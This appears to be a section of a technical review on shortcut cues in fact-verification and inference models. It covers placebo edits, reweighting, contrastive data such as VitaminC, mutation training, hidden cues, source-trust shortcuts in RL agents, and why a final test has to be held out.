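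### Placebo edits

A placebo edit would help separate the effect of a cue from the effect of being edited. The same language model rewrites the same examples to a similar extent but leaves the suspected cue in place. In the following example, the suspected cue is "not", which the model being tested may associate with "not supported". The passage, in which traffic first crosses the Arlen bridge in May 1931, supports all three versions.

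| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Original | The Arlen bridge did not open in 1951. |
| Cue removed | The Arlen bridge opened in a year other than 1951. |
| Placebo | The Arlen bridge did not open to traffic during 1951. |

If removing the cue lowers the probability of "not supported" by an average of 12 points and the placebo lowers it by an average of 5, only about 7 points are due to the cue. Without the placebo, a tester would attribute all 12 to the cue.

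UNMASK did not include such a comparison. The closest is Chen and Besenk's test with randomly chosen words. When the language model weakened or removed a random word, it exposed failures at a rate of 3.91%, which is 84% of the rate for words chosen by attribution. Most of the failures found with attribution therefore cannot be credited to the choice of word. But a random word is an imperfect control, because it may itself be a cue.

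A placebo also cannot correct for every invalid edit. Rewriting a sentence to avoid "not" is more likely to change its meaning than adding "to traffic" is, so the two sets of edits may contain different numbers of wrong labels. A person would need to check a sample from each set.

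## Attempts to remove shortcuts

Weakening a suspected cue in the training data is both a repair and a test of whether the model relied on it. If the retrained model does better where that cue misleads, the cue was probably part of the problem. But the model may also have switched to another cue or learned to recognise the repair, so the result depends on the choice of test.

Matching patent claims by length and deleting HotpotQA items with risky metadata both left cues that a model could still use. Mixing several kinds of negatives and adding clean examples worked better.

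### Reweighting give-away phrases

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* tries to weaken the give-away phrases in FEVER's claims, such as "did not", without adding any data. Each training example $i$ gets a weight $1+\alpha_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is at least zero. Among the claims that contain a phrase $w$, the weighted share with label $c$ is then

$$b_w^c = \frac{\sum_{i:\,w \in \text{claim}_i,\; y_i=c}(1+\alpha_i)}{\sum_{i:\,w\in \text{claim}_i}(1+\alpha_i)} .$$

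Before training, an optimiser chooses a weight for each example to even out these shares for all phrases at once. Training then multiplies each example's loss by its weight.

Suppose 100 claims contain "did not" and 83 of them are refuted, the same share as in FEVER. To lower that share to one third, reweighting must count each of the other 17 claims nearly ten times, including any that are wrongly labelled. Reweighting also works only if the shortcut has exceptions. In the toy dataset, a shared subject matches the heuristic label in every pair, so there are no exceptions to give more weight.

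On FEVER, the weights reduced the share for "did not" to 35%, as intended. To test whether the model had improved, the researchers built a symmetric test set by hand. For example, one original claim is that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, and its evidence, which places him in a Los Angeles street gang, refutes it. They added a claim that he moved from Cuba to California at 15, and evidence that he was born in Havana and never left the country. Each claim conflicts with its own evidence but agrees with the other claim's evidence. This gives four claim-evidence pairs, in which each text appears once with each label. The full set has 956 pairs.

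| Test pairs | Training | BERT | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | ordinary | 86.2% | 80.8% |
| FEVER | reweighted | 84.6% | 76.0% |
| New pairs | ordinary | 58.3% | 55.9% |
| New pairs | reweighted | 61.6% | 59.3% |

A model that ignored the evidence would get two of every four pairs right, so if it got the original pair right, it would get only one of the three new ones right. BERT's 58.3% therefore suggests it already made some use of the evidence before the repair.

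Reweighting narrowed BERT's gap between the two test sets from 27.9 to 23.0 points, but a third of that reduction came from lower accuracy on FEVER. This suggests that give-away phrases caused some of the errors. Most of the gap remains, perhaps because the new sentences are harder in other ways or because the model uses cues other than phrases in the claim.

### Contrastive evidence

Another approach is to collect data in which the cue cannot predict the label. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) built VitaminC, a dataset based on Wikipedia edits. Annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and found that 35% of the edits changed a fact. For each of these, they usually wrote two claims, one supported only by the old sentence and one only by the new. For example, one edit raised the Prius family's sales from 4.7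 to 5.264 million, so one claim put sales below 5 million and the other above.

Each claim therefore appears with two nearly identical sentences that require different answers, so a model that reads only the claim, or only checks whether the subjects match, cannot get both right. In the toy dataset, a contrasting passage for the bridge claim would be "Traffic first crossed the Arlen bridge in May 1951."

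The table shows results for ALBERT-xlarge, a relative of BERT. The last column gives the share of FEVER claims on which the model changed its verdict when given contrasting evidence.

| Training data | FEVER | Adversarial claims | Symmetric set | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.47% | 72.58% | 87.08% | 64.59% |
| FEVER and MNLI | 96.81% | 69.97% | 89.75% | 70.44% |
| FEVER and VitaminC | 96.05% | 80.94% | 94.80% | 90.94% |

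The gain on the symmetric set is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had been trained on similar examples. A third of VitaminC consists of FEVER pairs that annotators had extended using the method used to build the symmetric set. The adversarial claims are a better check, because participants in a separate competition wrote them to defeat models trained on FEVER.

More data alone does not explain the improvement. Adding MNLI did not help on the adversarial claims. When Schuster and colleagues fixed the total at 100,000 examples, accuracy on both difficult sets rose as VitaminC's share increased. Accuracy on FEVER fell by less than half a point, a much smaller drop than reweighting caused. The main drawback was the human work required, since about 70 people wrote and reviewed the claims.

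### Training on mutated examples

Programs can produce contrasting examples far more cheaply. Huang, Ren and Zhu (2023), in *Combating Short Circuit Behavior in Natural Language Reasoning*, worked with multiple-choice questions, in which a model reads a premise and picks the choice that fits it. Models can often pick the right choice without the premise, much as claim-only models can guess a verdict. The researchers tried two operations, both as tests and as extra training data:

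- **Crossover** replaces a question's wrong choice with the right choice from another question. Both choices were written as correct answers, so the general style of a correct answer no longer helps.
- **Mutation** swaps two neighbouring words in a choice to create a wrong one, such as "Deb said yes Tim to 's marriage proposal".

A model can reject the mutated choice because it is ungrammatical, without reading the premise. Huang and colleagues recognised this and left mutation out of their tests of whether a model ignores the premise. They still used mutation for training and included it in their broader "stress" score.

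The table shows the results of XLNet, another pretrained model, on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects. The crossover score covers only questions that the model originally answered correctly.

| Extra training data | Original test | Crossover test | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.40% | 60.26% | 57.71% |
| Back-translated text | 63.20% | 65.51% | 61.06% |
| Crossover | 67.80% | 94.69% | 75.42% |
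| Mutation | 62.20% | 57.23% | 71.10% |
| Both operations | 67.20% | 83.93% | 81.32% |

Mutation training raised the stress score by 13 points and lowered the crossover score by 3. Across three models and four datasets, it raised the stress score every time, by 4 to 23 points, but its effect on the crossover score ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 22. Some of the stress gain probably came from models learning to spot bad grammar. Mutated choices make up 16% to 19% of the stress tests, and other operations can also leave grammatical errors, as in "They didn't called the police".

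The near-perfect crossover scores have a similar weakness, because the training examples were also made by crossover. A choice taken from another question is also usually on a different subject, so a model could learn to reject it by matching subjects, as the toy dataset's random passages also encourage. Crossover may therefore teach this shortcut while removing another.

The original test offers some independent evidence. On COPA, which has only 500 training questions, crossover raised accuracy for all three models. But when both operations were used, RoBERTa's accuracy on the original test fell on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 3.8 points.

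### When reliance moves to a hidden cue

With natural data, it is hard to tell whether a repaired model has learned the task or another cue. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) therefore built six datasets in which they controlled both the task and the cues. Three involve comparing sequences of numbers and three involve language. Each contains a real task, a known cue that the repair targets and a hidden cue that it doesn't target.

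In one language task, the model has to recognise synonyms, as in "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness". The known cue is the verb, since "hate" is replaced by "like" in some implied pairs and by "love" in some others. The hidden cue is a pair of opening phrases, which match in implied pairs and differ in the rest.

The researchers tested three repairs on BERT, all of which use a biased model that predicts the label from the known cue:

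1. Reweighting gives an example less weight the more confidently the biased model predicts its label.
2. A product of experts multiplies the biased model's probabilities by the main model's and trains on the combined prediction. The main model then gains little from learning the cue as well.
3. Confidence regularisation trains a new model to imitate the original one, but with less confidence where the cue gives the label away.

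The table shows the results of reweighting. Reliance is the probability that a prediction agrees with the cue, so 0.5 means no reliance and 1 means the model always follows the cue. Accuracy is measured on test examples that contain neither cue.

| Task | Known cue, before and after | Hidden cue, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first numbers | 0.986 / 0.501 | 0.534 / 0.590 | 94.5% / 94.0% |
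| Compare sums | 0.978 / 0.499 | 0.606 / 0.904 | 83.0% / 80.1% |
| Divisibility | 0.979 / 0.501 | 0.687 / 0.995 | 49.9% / 49.9% |
| Synonyms | 0.902 / 0.486 | 0.750 / 0.999 | 67.6% / 67.1% |
| Logic | 0.847 / 0.492 | 0.637 / 0.904 | 100.0% / 99.7% |
| Common sense | 0.924 / 0.474 | 0.727 / 1.000 | 50.2% / 51.1% |

Reliance on the hidden cue rose in all six tasks, and accuracy barely changed. A tester who checked only the known cue would report six successes. The product of experts also increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks. Confidence regularisation increased it in only three, but often left more reliance on the known cue.

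BERT's accuracy on the hard tasks, divisibility and common sense, stayed near 50% after every attempt to remove the hidden cue from the data, so something other than the shortcut had prevented it from learning them. On the easiest of the three number tasks, comparing first numbers, reweighting raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%. Removing a cue can help when the model is able to learn the task but has relied on the cue instead.

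Ravichander and colleagues also added wrong labels to the synonym data. As the share of wrong labels grew, models repaired by reweighting or a product of experts relied more on the hidden cue. This suggests a risk for heuristically labelled data, but artificial datasets with two cues cannot show how often this happens in practice. A check with the larger DeBERTa model led to the same conclusions as BERT.

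### Why removing one cue can hurt

A simple model explains part of this behaviour. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) considers a linear classifier whose inputs are one real feature and several independent cues. A cue that agrees with the label with probability $\rho$ has strength $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, and the real feature's strength has the same form. A repair trains the classifier on edited examples in which a cue is random, which reduces the weight on that cue to zero. The classifier is right when the real feature and the remaining cues that point to the right label have a greater total strength than the remaining cues that point to the wrong one.

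In one of Alavi's examples, the real feature agrees with the label 80% of the time (strength 1.39), and three cues agree 95% (2.94), 88% (1.99) and 60% (0.41) of the time. The table gives the margin for two kinds of test example on which the real feature is correct. A negative margin means a mistake.

| Cues removed | Only the 88% cue misleads | All three cues mislead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | −3.96 |
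| The 95% cue | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| The 95% and 88% cues | 1.79 | 0.98 |

Removing the strongest cue creates new mistakes because that cue had been outweighing the misleading one, but worst-case performance still improves. After a second cue is removed, the real feature outweighs whatever cues remain, so the weakest can stay.

The same pattern appeared in composite photographs of birds, where the background and a watermark were both cues to the type of bird. Removing reliance on the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing reliance on both cues raised accuracy on images where both were misleading to 98.2%, from 66.5% with ordinary training.

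### Imperfect editors and checkers

These repairs assume that the edits keep the correct label, but a checker may accept an edit that changes it. In the linear example with only the 60% cue left, the classifier tolerates such errors in up to a third of its training examples. It tolerates fewer errors when more cues remain.

Bad edits did more harm with real images. When the repair covered only the background, 5% bad edits cut accuracy in the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted that the model would tolerate 10%. A corrected formula, which accounts for the unequal numbers of the two types of bird, gives a tolerance of 3%, but Alavi derived it after seeing the failure.

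To find cues automatically, Alavi's program compares images that a model gets wrong or nearly wrong with ones it classifies confidently. Language and vision models describe the differences, and the program tests each suspected cue by editing it. Alavi predicted that the program would confirm the true shortcut on at least four of five datasets, with at least half of the confirmed descriptions naming it. Under the strict scoring rule, which accepted only listed keywords, the program succeeded on two datasets, so the results did not support the prediction. Under a more lenient rule, also set in advance, which accepted plurals such as "animals" for "animal", it succeeded on four. Both counts come from a single discovery run per dataset.

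The statistical test did little to separate good guesses from bad ones. In the first round, it rejected none of the 89 suspected cues that the program could test with exact edits. The original control edits, slight changes in brightness or blur, were also too weak. The test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a forest background with another land background. Adding a placebo comparison afterwards reduced false confirmations to zero and kept every real cue from the first round.

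Finding a cue was also easier than removing it. With exact edits made from the benchmarks' own components, worst-group accuracy reached 98.0%, 93.5% and 94.1% on three image datasets. With edits from an image generator, it reached only 78.9%, 80.0% and 72.0%, though this was still better than ordinary training on all three. The generator rarely damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background type.

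For text, discovery failed on word overlap, the kind of cue that matters most for claims and evidence. Alavi trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS, where word overlap is a misleading cue.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS | HANS, not implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Cues found from mistakes | 84.5% | 62.8% | 26.9% |
| All 12 kinds of rewrite, no search | 84.5% | 64.7% | 31.7% |
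| Product of experts, told about the HANS cues | 83.3% | 69.8% | 58.5% |

Most of the cues the search confirmed were stylistic. It never proposed word overlap, because the word statistics covered one sentence at a time and the language model that read the pairs did not detect the relation between the two sentences. The search would probably miss subject matching for the same reason. The rewrites were also a poor remedy, since at most 2.1% of the accepted ones had full word overlap without implication. The method that was given the cue in advance did far better, but its advantage came from prior knowledge of the test.

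### Agents that trust the source label

Repairs can also target information that a model should use for one purpose but not another. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* sets the rule that the reliability labels in its swap test may affect a model's confidence and its requests for more evidence, but not its verdict, which should depend only on the text. Other rules are defensible, such as giving no verdict when every source is unreliable.

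Swapping the "high" and "low" labels often broke this rule. One claim was that people had not practised social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. Raising the label of one source changed a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's verdict from supported to refuted in all five training runs. "Refuted" happened to be correct, but the text of the evidence had not changed.

Reinforcement learning made the larger, 8-billion-parameter model worse. In the main experiment, the share of confident verdicts that changed after a swap rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. The reward did not refer to source labels, but every training claim with a low-trust source was labelled "refuted", so the model could learn this artefact.

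The proposed repair trains the model on each claim twice, once with the original source labels and once with them swapped, and rewards the same verdict both times. A second version adds a reward for giving matching verdicts. The researchers tested the smaller model on two changes that neither version had trained on. The table gives the percentage-point difference in the share of altered verdicts relative to ordinary reinforcement learning.

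| Change to the source labels | Used in training | Swapped labels | With added consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap high and low | yes | −1.12 | −1.60 |
| Remove all labels | no | −1.35 | −1.43 |
| Lower each label one step | no | −0.57 | +0.42 |

The version with the extra reward did better on the swap, but on lowered labels it did worse than the simpler version in all three matched runs, so it had partly adapted to the change used in training. The simpler version's gain on lowered labels was too small to distinguish from zero.

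Even the simpler repair had modest effects. It reduced switches to or from "not enough information", but not switches between "supported" and "refuted". In the larger model, it had no detectable effect on the share of verdicts that changed.

### Keeping a test for the end

A test used to guide a repair cannot also serve as the final test. The problem is clearest when the training data includes the test's examples, or others made the same way, because the model may then pass by recognising signs of the edit, such as ungrammatical choices.

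The rule also applies when a developer looks only at the scores. Suppose a developer tries 20 repairs that have no effect, so the model's true accuracy stays at 80%. On a test of 400 items, chance moves each score by about two points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will on average be nearly four points too high. The developer will choose that repair and report a gain that a new test would not reproduce.

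Alavi builds the same condition into a proof that puts an upper limit on a repaired model's error under a known set of edits. The limit allows for the checker's mistakes. It holds only if neither the data nor the audit of the checker was used to choose the model or the edits, and it does not cover cues outside the set of edits.

New items from the same generator carry the same traces, so the final test should also include at least one kind of change that the developer never used. For the toy dataset, a developer could train on changed years and on passages about the right subject that do not support the claim, and keep negated copies, changed names and a set of real pairs with clean labels for the final test. If the model fails those tests and the developer repairs it again, the tests have become part of the repair, and the next version needs new ones.
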